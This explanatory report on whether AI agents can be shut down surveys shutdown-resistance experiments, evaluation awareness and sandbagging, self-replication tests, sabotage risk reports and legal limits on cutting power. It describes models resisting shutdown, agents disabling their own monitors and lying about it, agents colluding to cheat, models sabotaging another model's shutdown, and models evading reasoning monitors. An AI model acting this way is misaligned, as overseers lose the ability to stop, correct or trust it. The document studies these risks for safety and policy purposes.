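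The philosopher Elliott Thornley defines the shutdown problem as designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Suppose an agent values finishing its job at 10 and a shutdown at 0, and expects a 50% chance that someone will press the button. Leaving the button alone has an expected value of 5, while interfering to reduce the chance to 10% has an expected value of 9. Thornley proved, under six assumptions, that an agent will reliably try to prevent the pressing if it prefers what happens when the button stays unpressed, and will try to cause it if it has the opposite preference.

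Five of the assumptions are familiar principles of rational choice, such as transitive preferences. The sixth is that the agent cares only about the consequences of tampering with the button, not about the tampering itself. Thorstad objects that this is implausible once a person has asked the agent to stop. An agent that cares about people's wishes would mind defying the request, and would also treat the request as evidence that carrying on might do harm. Thorstad's dog, for example, would rather eat what it finds on a walk, but drops it when told to.

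The objection is sound, but it holds only if training has given the agent some respect for such requests. Thornley's theorem also doesn't cover agents with no preference either way, and researchers have trained simple agents in simulated grids to have no preference between shorter and longer runs. Thorstad complains that these agents pass up chances to do more useful work. The mathematics can't show which kind of agent a given language model resembles, so researchers have to test the model.

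### Palisade's experiments

The best-known test comes from *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*, which Palisade Research published in September 2025. The researchers gave thirteen models a list of maths problems, and each model had to run a command to get the next one. Partway through, they told the model that its next request would start a script that would shut it down. They counted the model as resisting if it still answered later problems.

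According to Thorstad, the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. These rates are less alarming than they sound, because the models had instructions to solve the problems and none to accept a shutdown. When the researchers added an instruction to allow it, the rate dropped to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time when told to comply even if this interfered with its task, and 2% of the time when told that shutdown had priority over "literally any other instruction".

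Most models also resisted more when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, according to a Palisade finding quoted in *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal analysis of how people can halt AI agents. The system prompt contains the standing instructions that a developer gives a model before a user's first message. The finding is awkward for developers because the system prompt is the natural place for a rule that should apply to every user.

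Thorstad thinks the results largely show a problem with one of the thirteen models, and that the other twelve might even be evidence against widespread resistance. That seems too generous, because a 2% resistance rate under a plain instruction, though low during a maths quiz, would be high for an agent running a company's servers.

### Confusion or self-preservation?

Researchers at Google DeepMind built a similar environment and came to a simpler explanation. In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, they argue that the models had two conflicting instructions, to solve the problems and to accept the shutdown, and couldn't tell which came first. They ran Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times under each of several conditions:

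| What the researchers told the model | How often it complied at once |
|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown until the warning appeared | 7% |
| A shutdown message may appear, and you must comply | 84% |
| Complying has priority over everything else, and this is how to do it | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace you after we wipe this machine | 100% |
| Shut down now that you have finished the task | 100% |

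The 7% isn't comparable with Palisade's figures because Palisade counted only successful resistance, while the DeepMind researchers counted anything other than immediate compliance. A model that looked around before complying therefore counted as a failure. Many of the failures were attempts to submit answers early or save work.

The last two rows are the strongest evidence against a survival drive. A model that valued its own continuation should have resisted most when the researchers threatened to replace it, or at least resisted sometimes once its task was done. With the clearer instructions, o3 and o4-mini also made no attempt to avoid shutdown in 500 runs. The researchers conclude that the environment shows a risk of accidents more than a model pursuing its own agenda. They don't rule out a mild preference for self-preservation, or that resistance might return in a different environment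 or a larger sample. Even no failures in 1,000 runs is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%.

While the DeepMind researchers were writing, Palisade published follow-up tests in which clearer instructions reduced resistance but didn't eliminate it. The DeepMind researchers tried Palisade's wording in their own environment and found that it did work less well than theirs, so the two groups largely agree on the facts. Palisade's best evidence against the ambiguity explanation is probably Grok 4. It still resisted two times in three when told to accept shutdown even at the expense of the task, an instruction that leaves little room for confusion about priorities.

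A commenter on the DeepMind post objected that "staying on helps me finish" is the reasoning people have worried about for years, and that an explicit instruction overrides it only in the one case somebody thought to mention. One of the researchers replied that the experiment is evidence only of reasoning about a single assigned task, which is different from a general tendency, learned in training, to preserve oneself whatever the task.

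The commenter is right that an agent can be hard to stop even if it has no survival instinct. The agent's motive makes no immediate difference to the engineer trying to halt it, but it does affect the remedy. A developer can fix a confusing instruction in an afternoon, but might have to retrain a model that puts its task first no matter how clear the instruction is.

### Results on 2026 models

Newer models have replaced most of those in these experiments. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, October 2026) reports 63,000 tests of seven later models. The researchers took recordings of agents working on programming tasks, cut each one at some point, inserted a request to stop and asked a model to continue. They used 50 recordings from each of two coding benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, and 50 from real sessions between developers and a coding agent. They tried six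 different requests at ten points in each recording.

An agent that reads "stop now" normally can't tell whether its operator wrote it or a stranger planted it, and the earlier experiments had left this problem open. So the researchers let the model check a digital signature on the request before deciding. They counted a response as non-compliant if the model postponed, refused or carried on working.

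Overall, models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on the real sessions. The researchers also ran a smaller set of tests without the signature check, and a third set in which they hid an unauthorised order to stop in the files or query results that the agent was reading. In that third set, stopping was the mistake. These are the results on Terminal-Bench:

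| Model | Didn't stop, with signature check | Didn't stop, no signature check | Wrongly stopped for a planted order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

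Some of what looks like resistance is a reasonable defence against sabotage. Anthropic's Fable 5 has one of the worst results in the middle column, but it hardly ever obeyed a planted order, and it always stopped once it could check who was asking. Gemini 3.1 Pro does much better in the middle column, but a stranger who could get text into its files could halt it about four times in five.

Doubt about who is asking can't explain all of the non-compliance. In the real developer sessions, 60.8% of the non-compliant responses (slightly under 1% of all responses) came after the model had checked the signature and learned that it was genuine. The most common reason models gave there was that the task came first. In one benchmark test, Kimi K3 was warned that it had used 95% of its budget and must stop, and it wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". Biyani and colleagues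 caution that a model's stated reason may not be what drives its behaviour.

Failure rates also varied widely with the wording of the request. In the developer sessions, Qwen failed to comply 6.1% of the time overall but 18.2% when the request was a plain "Stop now, please". Kimi's rate was 1.8% overall and 7.4% when the request cited an emergency elsewhere in the company. A tester who used only one wording could have made either model look three or four times better or worse.

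Grok 4's 72% and Grok 4.6's 0.4% come from tests that measured different things, so the difference doesn't show that xAI solved the problem. In Palisade's tests, a script would really stop the model unless the model interfered with it. In *ShutdownMod* there was nothing to interfere with, and in the benchmark tests the researchers never executed the models' commands. *ShutdownMod* measures whether a model follows instructions, and failing to do so is less serious than interfering with a shutdown. Its scoring is also strict in places. Almost a fifth of the non-compliant responses in the developer sessions came from models that agreed to stop and didn't ask for more time, but chose the option for postponing.

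In 2026, researchers in Berkeley and Santa Cruz tested whether models protect each other. They found that Gemini 3 Flash, for example, sometimes disabled the shutdown mechanism of another model with which it had worked well before. Fortune (2026) contrasts this with work at Google DeepMind, where scheming and sabotage for self-preservation almost disappeared once the prompts stopped stressing the importance of the goal. Dawn Song, one of the Berkeley and Santa Cruz researchers, said that their prompts contained no such language. If so, conflicting instructions are a less convincing explanation here than for the maths problems. Song and her colleagues suggest that models may be imitating human loyalty in their training data, or may have a general aversion to harming other agents (Fortune), but these are guesses. Whichever is right, the behaviour should worry a company that uses one AI system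 to supervise and halt another.

### OpenAI's published cases

Nobody designed the incidents at OpenAI to provoke resistance, so they are more realistic than the experiments but harder to interpret. By October 16, 2026, the company had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that most happened in May or June and came to light months later. In one, on June 26, a model paid for something with a stranger's cryptocurrency to complete a test, and OpenAI found out in September.

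In both this case and the Medicare breach, an agent did something nobody had authorised, but no agent defied an order to stop. OpenAI's agents came closest to defying one in the events leading up to their attack on the AI firm Hugging Face. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), staff didn't notice for weeks that a group of models under test were colluding to cheat. Two days after staff cleaned up the compromised system, the agents broke out again. Scientific American reports that the agents also found a new way to collaborate after the company had removed the old one. Staff shut the agents down only after the attack in July.

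OpenAI had partly lost control of the agents, by its own definition. Its attempts to correct them failed, but the shutdown evidently worked once staff ordered it. Staff did not order it sooner because they did not know there was anything to stop.

Two later cases are more directly relevant. On October 3, an agent doing routine engineering work switched off safety alerts meant for OpenAI's security team. Three days later, an agent running on GPT-6 Astra removed its own monitor and told the programmer that it hadn't (The Korea Times, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors*, 2026). *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (Zorz, 2026) adds that neither case received the top severity rating, which would have alerted the security team immediately, and that nothing stopped either run automatically.

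According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI says this could be "benign" over-persistence, but it has no "satisfying explanation" yet. It is developing tests to find out whether its models were overzealous in following instructions or have a particular tendency to evade monitoring. This is much the same dispute as the one over Palisade's maths problems, but it concerns real work.

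Neither agent resisted a shutdown, since nobody had ordered one. But people can stop an agent in time only if they know something is wrong, so an agent that disables its monitor may delay shutdown longer than one that openly refuses. A legal trigger based only on refusals would not cover this. California's SB 53 might cover the Astra case under its rule on deceptive models, but it would be hard to argue that one coding job showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

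OpenAI and Anthropic, which had similar incidents, put much of the blame for the earlier agents' behavior on operational mistakes that gave agents internet access and on tasks so hard that the agents "cheated" (ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*). The AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, whom Forlini quotes, suspects that automated graders had rewarded successful cheating in training. These explanations are compatible, since an impossible task gives a model an occasion to cheat and past rewards for cheating make it more likely to do so. In both, the agents were trying to complete a task and need not have wanted to survive.

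A good test result would have given little assurance that these incidents would not happen. OpenAI reported in September that, in a test based on the Hugging Face attack, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did. Within weeks, an Astra agent had removed its monitor. The test may well have been accurate, but it measured a different behaviour from removing a monitor. In July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) had already described failures in a long-running model that the company's pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access to that model, wrote new tests based on the failures, and later restored limited access.

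The published cases can't show how often agents misbehave. OpenAI initially withheld an incident in which its agents took over a German wiki, because it was "similar to the ones we'd shared" (Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*). *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework* (Kanchwala) reports that the six September cases arose in training and evaluation and involved unreleased models. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* collects 44 cases of agents acting against their users' intentions and excludes tests designed to provoke this. Almost half come from Anthropic's own reports on its models. This probably reflects how much Anthropic publishes, so a regulator that counted incidents would penalise the most open companies.

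### What a rate of resistance can trigger

Suppose a law required extra safeguards for any model that fails to stop in more than 5% of tests. In Biyani and colleagues' main tests, Qwen would be below the limit on SWE-bench, at 0.9%, and above it on Terminal-Bench, at 11.7%. Fable 5 would score 0% or 23% on Terminal-Bench depending on whether it could check the signature. Because the rate depends on the setting, the law would have to specify the tasks, the wording of the requests, the means of verifying them, and what counts as failing to stop. It should also require measuring how often the model obeys planted orders, since a developer could otherwise comply by training a model to halt for anyone.

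Even a well-specified rate measures how likely a system is to resist shutdown, and is little evidence of whether people could have stopped it anyway. Like OpenAI's tiers, the rate describes only the model. *The Law of Stop* points out that a model only produces output, which a separate program turns into actions.

Suppose one agent ignores 12% of requests to stop, but its operator can always end the program from outside. A second agent ignores only 0.1%, but it holds the administrator passwords for the machines it runs on, and half the times it ignores a request, the operator can't end the program either. The first agent ignores requests 120 times as often, but only the second is ever impossible for its operator to stop. That happens once in every 2,000 requests, and the consequences could be very serious.

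A high rate of resistance in tests is still useful as an early warning. It could justify more testing, or a rule that the agent may not change its own permissions or monitoring. These measures impose little burden, and a regulator can lift them if the test proves misleading. A high rate would be weak grounds for an emergency order to suspend the model, because it doesn't show that anyone has lost control or is about to. The most useful response may be to require the developer to demonstrate, on the real servers, that its staff can end the program without the agent's cooperation.

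## Can anyone tell before release whether an AI system could still be stopped?

A demonstration on real servers shows whether staff can end a program today. Before releasing a model, a developer needs to know whether people could still stop it next year, often on machines that belong to somebody else. For the server agent, that involves three questions:

- Would the agent resist an order to stop?
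- If it resisted, could it succeed, for instance by copying itself to another machine?
- Could the engineers, the cloud provider or the authorities stop it if they had to?

Experiments with stop requests show only whether an agent would resist being stopped, while tests of hacking and self-copying measure whether it could resist successfully. People's ability to stop it depends on passwords, staffing, contracts and the electricity supply. If the only engineer who can end the program is asleep, even an agent that is willing to stop may keep running.

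### What the halting problem rules out

One well-known argument concludes that nobody can ever be sure. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, which a journal published in 2021, call a machine containable if some control procedure would block it whenever its program was going to harm people and let it run otherwise. Such a procedure would have to predict harm. They argue that this is impossible because of the halting problem, the task of telling whether a given program will eventually finish or run forever. Alan Turing proved that no single procedure can do this correctly for every program and every input. The argument then goes as follows:

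1. Suppose that a procedure could always tell whether a program will harm people.
2. Take any program and run it in isolation, where it can't hurt anyone. Add an instruction to do something harmful once it finishes.
3. The combined program does harm if the original program finishes, and otherwise does none.
4. The harm-predicting procedure would therefore reveal whether the original program finishes. Since this could be any program, the procedure would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

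For example, a program could look for an even number above 2 that isn't the sum of two primes, and delete a firm's backups if it finds one. To predict whether the backups are safe, a checker would have to settle Goldbach's conjecture, which has been unsolved since 1742.

The proof is sound, but it supports much less than the paper's title suggests, because it only rules out a procedure that works for every program. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014) notes that a procedure can still answer the halting problem correctly for some inputs. The proof also assumes that the procedure must never block a harmless program. A cautious checker could block every program it can't clear, which would stop all the harmful programs but also some useful ones. An engineer can protect the backups from the Goldbach program without knowing any number theory,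 by removing its permission to delete them.

Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate part of this reply. They accept that engineers can verify restricted kinds of program, such as those that schedule trains, but argue that a superintelligence would be useless under such restrictions because it has to run arbitrary programs and respond to the whole state of the world. Their argument gives good reason to doubt that anyone will verify the model itself, but less reason to doubt that someone could verify the small program around it, which holds the passwords and can end the process. Even if that program were verified, a very persuasive system might talk an engineer into handing over a password, and a proof about software can't rule that out.

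They also concede that people run billions of programs without a formal guarantee of safety and trust them for practical purposes, but they doubt that the same trust would be justified for a superintelligence. The mathematics does not settle whether a particular agent on particular servers could be stopped, so developers have to rely on evidence.

### What clean tests can show

Suppose the server agent obeys all 3,000 stop requests in a test. If its true failure rate were *p*, the chance of 3,000 successes would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰, which is about 5% when *p* is 0.1%. A tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. For *N* trials without a failure, *CORE-RL* (2026) gives the limit as roughly 1 − δ^(1/*N*), where δ is the accepted chance of being wrong. At 95% confidence, this is close to 3/*N*.

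At a million uses a day, a failure rate of 0.1% would mean 1,000 failures a day. The true rate may be zero, but the test can't rule out that many failures. Lowering the limit to one failure a day would take about 3 million trials without a failure, and lowering it to one a year would take about 1.1 billion.

Real misbehaviour can be too rare to show up in a test of 3,000 trials. When Anthropic monitored its internal use of Claude Opus 5, it caught the model trying to get round safety filters or network restrictions and, more rarely, to access a service illegitimately. These attempts occurred in fewer than 0.01% of the monitored completions. At a rate of exactly 0.01%, 3,000 trials would turn up no cases about 74% of the time, while a million completions a day would produce about 100 cases daily.

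Clean tests still provide some evidence, and Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much. Kaur compares two hypotheses, a given rate of harmful outputs and half that rate, and starts by treating them as equally likely. The calculation uses 520 trials, the number of prompts in AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests. If the higher rate is 1%, 520 clean trials should lower the probability of that hypothesis from 50% to about 7%, which is strong evidence against it. If the higher rate is 0.1%, they lower it only to about 44%. In that second case, one failure in the 520 trials would shift the probability more than a clean result, raising it to about 61%.

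More trials help, but below some rate no practical number is enough. Kaur finds that 100,000 clean trials can't even halve the odds of the higher rate if that rate is below about 1 in 70,000. Better-chosen trials give more evidence each. Suppose a team of skilled testers would get a dangerous model to misbehave 90% of the time and an acceptable one 10% of the time. If the team tries once and fails, the probability that the model is dangerous falls from 50% to 10%, which is about as much evidence as 4,400 clean prompts give in the 0.1% case. To test whether an agent resists being stopped, a developer would learn more by giving it the administrator passwords, a nearly finished task and a reason to carry on than by repeating an easy stop request thousands of times.

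Testers also have to account for kinds of failure they haven't seen. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) gives an upper limit, updated during testing, on the chance that the next input produces a new kind of failure. A developer can keep testing until the limit falls below a chosen threshold, and then release the model. The guarantee applies to inputs drawn independently from the same source as the test inputs, so it would not cover customers who use the agent for tasks the testers never included. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) similarly warns that statistical certificates for agents hold only under assumptions that audits don't test, and that changing those assumptions can substantially change the certified limit.

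### Models that can tell they are being tested

The bound of 0.1% also assumes that the agent behaves the same way in tests and in use. It may not if it has evaluation awareness, the ability to tell that it is being tested. Suppose the agent recognises 90% of tests and always obeys in those. Only 300 of the 3,000 trials are then evidence of how it behaves in use, so the bound on its failure rate there rises from 0.1% to 1%, or 10,000 failures a day. If it recognises every test, clean trials set no bound, however many are run.

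Fortune's *‘I think you’re testing me’* (2025) reports that Apollo Research, which tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, couldn't rule out that the model's low rate of deception was "at least partially driven by its evaluation awareness". Anthropic still considered the model safe but called the finding an urgent sign that its test scenarios needed to be more realistic. Anthropic also altered the model's internal activity to suppress this awareness, which, according to *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026), made misaligned actions more likely in some scenarios designed to tempt the model.

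The simplest way to measure test awareness is to count how often a model writes in its reasoning that it may be in a test. By that measure, Anthropic found significantly more test awareness in Claude Sonnet 5 than in earlier models. But a model can detect a test without mentioning it, and Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5's awareness was "not always verbalized".

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) compares signs of test awareness in the internal activity of six open-weight models with signs in their answers. For each model, the researchers looked for a pattern of internal activity that separated test questions from real users' messages. They derived it from 16 pairs of prompts, in which one prompt told the model it was talking to a real user and the other told it that it was talking to an AI evaluator. At the best layer of each model, the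 pattern ranked a random test question as more test-like than a random real message over 70% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. But another AI system found no sign of awareness in at least 93.9% of the models' answers.

The internal pattern also barely predicted which answers would mention a test. The correlation never exceeded 0.19 in any model, and for most of them a random pattern predicted just as well. A developer therefore can't assume that a model mentions being tested as often as it notices. The internal measure may also mislead, because benchmark questions differ in style from casual chats, and a pattern that separates the two needn't mean that the model has drawn any conclusion about being tested. But Heidari and colleagues found that strengthening the pattern in four of the models made them mention tests more often, so it seems at least somewhat related to awareness.

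Researchers disagree about how much awareness of being tested changes a model's behaviour. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies that link it to more refusals and inflated safety scores. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes more mixed results. In one experiment, adding statements about being tested to a model's reasoning, or removing them, changed how often it acted covertly. In another, on open-weight models, doing this had little or no effect on the answers. The 90% figure in the calculation above could therefore be far too pessimistic for some models, but nobody has a reliable way to find the right figure for a new one.

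Heidari and colleagues cite a 2026 case in which an outside evaluator declined to assess whether a frontier model was misaligned, because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results would be unreliable. OpenAI released its model Astra, but six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), it expanded the document to explain that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

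### Whether resistance could succeed

It is hard to learn how a model would behave, so developers also test what it is able to do. An agent that can't get out of its server is easier to stop, whatever it tries to do. In April 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute published RepliBench, which divides self-replication into four jobs: obtaining a model's weights, getting computers to run them on, getting money or other resources, and keeping the copies running. The best model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had more than a 50% chance of succeeding within ten attempts on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks. Models could rent cloud servers and copy weights out of systems with simple security, but they struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would last.

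Those results are too old to reassure anyone about the models of late 2026, but they show why a self-replication score is hard to interpret. Failing at any of the four jobs would stop an agent that had to survive entirely by itself. An agent that can't pass a bank's identity check may not need to, though, if its employer has already given it a verified account with a cloud provider.

Developers use such results to argue that a model couldn't cause a given harm even if it tried. This is called an inability argument, and it is usually part of a safety case, a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence that a system is safe enough to deploy. In 2025, Google DeepMind used tests of stealth and awareness to make an inability argument about scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims of its own.

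An inability argument has the advantage that nobody has to know the model's motives. But it depends on the model trying its best in the tests, and a model may sandbag, or underperform on purpose. When OpenAI instructed Astra to sandbag in adversarial tests, the model could avoid detection by the systems that monitor its reasoning. These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, so they don't show that Astra does this unasked, but they make a poor score on a self-replication test less reassuring than it used to be. Inability arguments also stop working once models acquire the ability they were said to lack, and developers then have to argue that their safeguards are good enough.

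*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) works through a safety case for a fictional robot maker that wants an AI agent to write the code for its products. One claim in the safety case is that staff could take the agent down. Barrett and colleagues raise three difficulties of timing: the delay between detecting a problem and responding, the growth of the model's abilities while the claim is supposed to hold, and the code already inside robots that customers have bought. Stopping the agent wouldn't remove that code. A safety case for the underlying model would also help the robot maker, but they found that model developers don't currently make these available to their customers.

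### Anthropic's sabotage risk reports

Anthropic has gone furthest in writing such arguments down. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed the risk that the company's models would act on their own in ways that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. It concluded that this risk was very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic (2025) based this conclusion on the models' abilities, their tendencies, and the formal and informal safeguards around them. Two Anthropic employees and the outside evaluator METR reviewed the report.

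Anthropic began writing sabotage reports regularly because it could no longer tell clearly whether its models had crossed a capability threshold. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised a report for every future frontier model that was clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the new model crossed the threshold. It decided that the next model, Opus 4.6, hadn't crossed its threshold for automated research, but found that increasingly hard to rule out with confidence.

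Anthropic's Risk Report of February 2026 first considers what to expect before examining the model, based on experience with earlier models, the incentives in training, and the difficulty of producing a model that is subtly and consistently misaligned. It then claims that tests of the model itself reveal no dangerous, coherent goals. Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6 adds that the model isn't good enough at deception to invalidate this evidence, and that internal monitoring and security provide further protection.

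The claim about deception is especially important because a model that could deceive its testers would also undermine the test results. If several layers depend on the same assumption, they can fail together, and multiplying their chances of failure would greatly understate the total risk. For example, if three layers each have a 10% chance of failing and are independent, all three fail together in 1 case in 1,000. If one ability, such as skilled deception, defeats all three, they fail together in 1 case in 10.

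Outside review makes the reports more credible, within limits. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), based on an unredacted version that Anthropic provided, found that the report generally represented the evidence clearly, though further analysis would improve some parts. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) was more critical of a different section of the February report. The evaluators did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion about automated research. Since April, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, has been able to request an outside review and must approve the reviewers (Anthropic).

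But the reviews came too late to inform the release decisions. The pilot report concerned models that were already in use. Anthropic first published the Opus 4.6 report on February 10, and METR's published assessments of it covered versions from February 11 and March 3. Anthropic's largest change of mind came after incidents during cybersecurity tests made it less certain, which led it to put the risk of catastrophe from misalignment at "low rather than very low" in its assessment of Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

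The same August report shows how a safeguard can fail unnoticed. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary by a security blogger, points out that the company disclosed a gap in its filters for chemical and biological risks that it had missed for eleven months. The gap had nothing to do with sabotage, but any argument that people could stop a model because certain safeguards exist likewise depends on someone continuing to check that those safeguards are switched on.

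### Cutting the power

If a model did escape its developer's control, people might expect the authorities to turn off the electricity. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University paper from October, conclude that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could do this quickly within the law. They treat it as the last of six responses, each with its own way of failing:

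| Response | Who would act | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the problem | Developer or the firm using the model | The system hides what it is doing, or nobody is watching closely |
| Disconnect it voluntarily and cancel its passwords | Developer or cloud provider | It has accounts that nobody knows about |
| Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on machines the developer doesn't control |
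| Shut down the building | Data centre operator | The operator refuses, can't be reached or has been compromised, and a court order takes time |
| Force a network disconnection | Internet and data centre companies | Many firms must act, and missing one route is enough |
| Cut the grid connection | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power takes over, or the system moves to computers abroad |

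Colgan and colleagues describe five ways an order to cut an AI agent's power could fail, including difficulty finding the building where the agent is running, backup power on site, and several legal and institutional uncertainties. Running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so there are many more buildings to search, and they are smaller and less conspicuous. Backup power has already kept data centres running in two recent events when they lost their grid connection.

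Data centres can also disrupt power for others when they leave the grid. Quartz (2026) describes an incident in Fairfax County, Virginia, in which data centres switched to their generators all at once, and the grid operator and local utility had to act quickly to prevent widespread blackouts. An official who ordered several large sites off the grid would risk the same problem, and the computers inside might all keep running on generators.

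The Brown paper describes a fairly modest scenario. A mid-sized firm licenses a model, adapts it for commercial hacking work and runs it in a rented part of a data centre. The licence gives the developer no control over the adapted agent. Over several weeks the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, creates more passwords for itself, and feeds the firm false logs so that nothing looks wrong. The developer can't shut the agent down, and there has been no unusual catastrophe that would lead officials to set the law aside.

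A capable system could itself make several of the six responses fail, by deceiving the people who watch it and compromising the computers that would carry out a shutdown order. Colgan and colleagues say an adversarial system would try to do this. The chance that all six fail may therefore be higher than it seems, and the calculation about layers of a safety argument applies here too. Colgan and colleagues also complain that current proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how anyone would do it, which is a fair criticism of most of the shutdown bills of 2026.

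The study covers only American authorities, and only agents that can't quickly set themselves up elsewhere. Cutting the power would not stop an agent that can move faster than officials can find it. A more hopeful essay, *There may be powerful AI safety levers in the energy sector*, argues that energy could be a useful point of control where dangerous activity depends on large, concentrated and visible sites, such as those for frontier training runs. For example, before such a site is connected to the grid, regulators could require its operator to disclose what kinds of system it will run. The two positions are compatible, because controlling electricity is a reasonable way to supervise a giant data centre in advance, even though it is a poor way to stop a single agent running in a rented room in an emergency.

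Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) explains that strong AI systems run across many computers, so they can't be stopped by unplugging one machine, and that companies are experimenting with layers of defences that detect suspicious behaviour, stop agents and cut off their resources. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI set itself the goal of "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". Such procedures would help with an agent that does its damage in seconds, but not with an adapted copy on another firm's machines, as in the Brown scenario.

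### What makes a system hard to unplug

*Can't we just unplug it?*, an essay that grew out of a meeting with British foreign policy officials, sets aside the motives of AI systems and lists six properties that make anything hard to turn off. The essay calls this "un-unpluggability", and most of its comparisons have nothing to do with computers:

| Property | Comparison from the essay | What it could mean for the server agent |
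|---|---|---|
| Speed | A flash flood | It deletes the backups before anyone can react |
| Going unnoticed | A coup that relies on treachery | Its logs look normal |
| Redundancy | The internet | It runs on machines in three countries |
| Dependence | A large bank | Customers can't work without it |
| Defence | An army | It can lock engineers out of their accounts |
| Expansion | An invasive species | It starts more copies of itself |

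Enough of any one of the six can make a system very hard to stop. Only some of them require the system to act against its owner's wishes. For example, engineers deliberately build in redundancy so that a service survives a power cut, and customers depend more on a service the more useful it is. According to the essay, dependence is likely to be the most immediate obstacle, including emotional dependence on AI systems people regard as friends or partners. This seems right for ordinary commercial systems, where a manager who could end the program with one command may still hesitate for hours because of what else would stop working.

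When people depend on a system, those who could stop it may also disagree about whether to do so. If the server agent is leaking one customer's records while running the booking systems of fifty others, those fifty have a reason to oppose a shutdown. The essay suggests planning ahead to reduce the damage from turning a system off. For the server agent, that could be as simple as keeping an older program that can take bookings for a day.

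### The same model, harder to stop

Most of these properties can change after release without any change to the model. Suppose a firm runs a shutdown drill on the day it installs a server agent. The agent runs on one machine, two engineers know how to end the program, and the drill takes two minutes. A year later, the firm has copied the agent to three cloud providers for reliability and given it the passwords to all of them. One of the engineers has left, and a hospital now uses the service to order medicines. The model's weights are the same and the agent would get the same score on every capability benchmark, but a safe shutdown now takes six hours because the hospital has to switch to paper first.

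A system can also become easier to stop, for instance when a firm takes back passwords that its agent no longer needs. Anyone who reports that people can stop a system should therefore list the conditions under which this holds, such as where the agent runs, which passwords it has and who can end the program without the agent's cooperation. The firm should repeat the drill whenever one of these conditions changes, and on a fixed schedule in case nobody notices a change.

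A developer can't run these drills for thousands of customers, but it can require them in the licence and keep the ability to cut off customers that don't comply. The developer in the Brown scenario had given up that ability before anything went wrong. A developer that publishes the weights can't enforce such a requirement on the people who download them, and evidence from its own servers does little to show whether anyone could stop the downloaded copies.

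## Which kind of test is easier to game?

A developer that must demonstrate a shutdown drill to a regulator has a reason to schedule it for a day when shutdown is easy. Any test creates a similar incentive once failing it has serious consequences. Economists call this Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who pointed out in 1975, writing about British monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to break down once the authorities use it for control.

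Legal researchers use the term "governance misspecification" for the counterpart of this problem in law. Lawmakers often can't write their purpose directly into a rule, so they use a measurable proxy that normally goes along with that purpose. The rule fails when the proxy no longer matches the purpose, either because somebody manipulates the proxy or because circumstances change.

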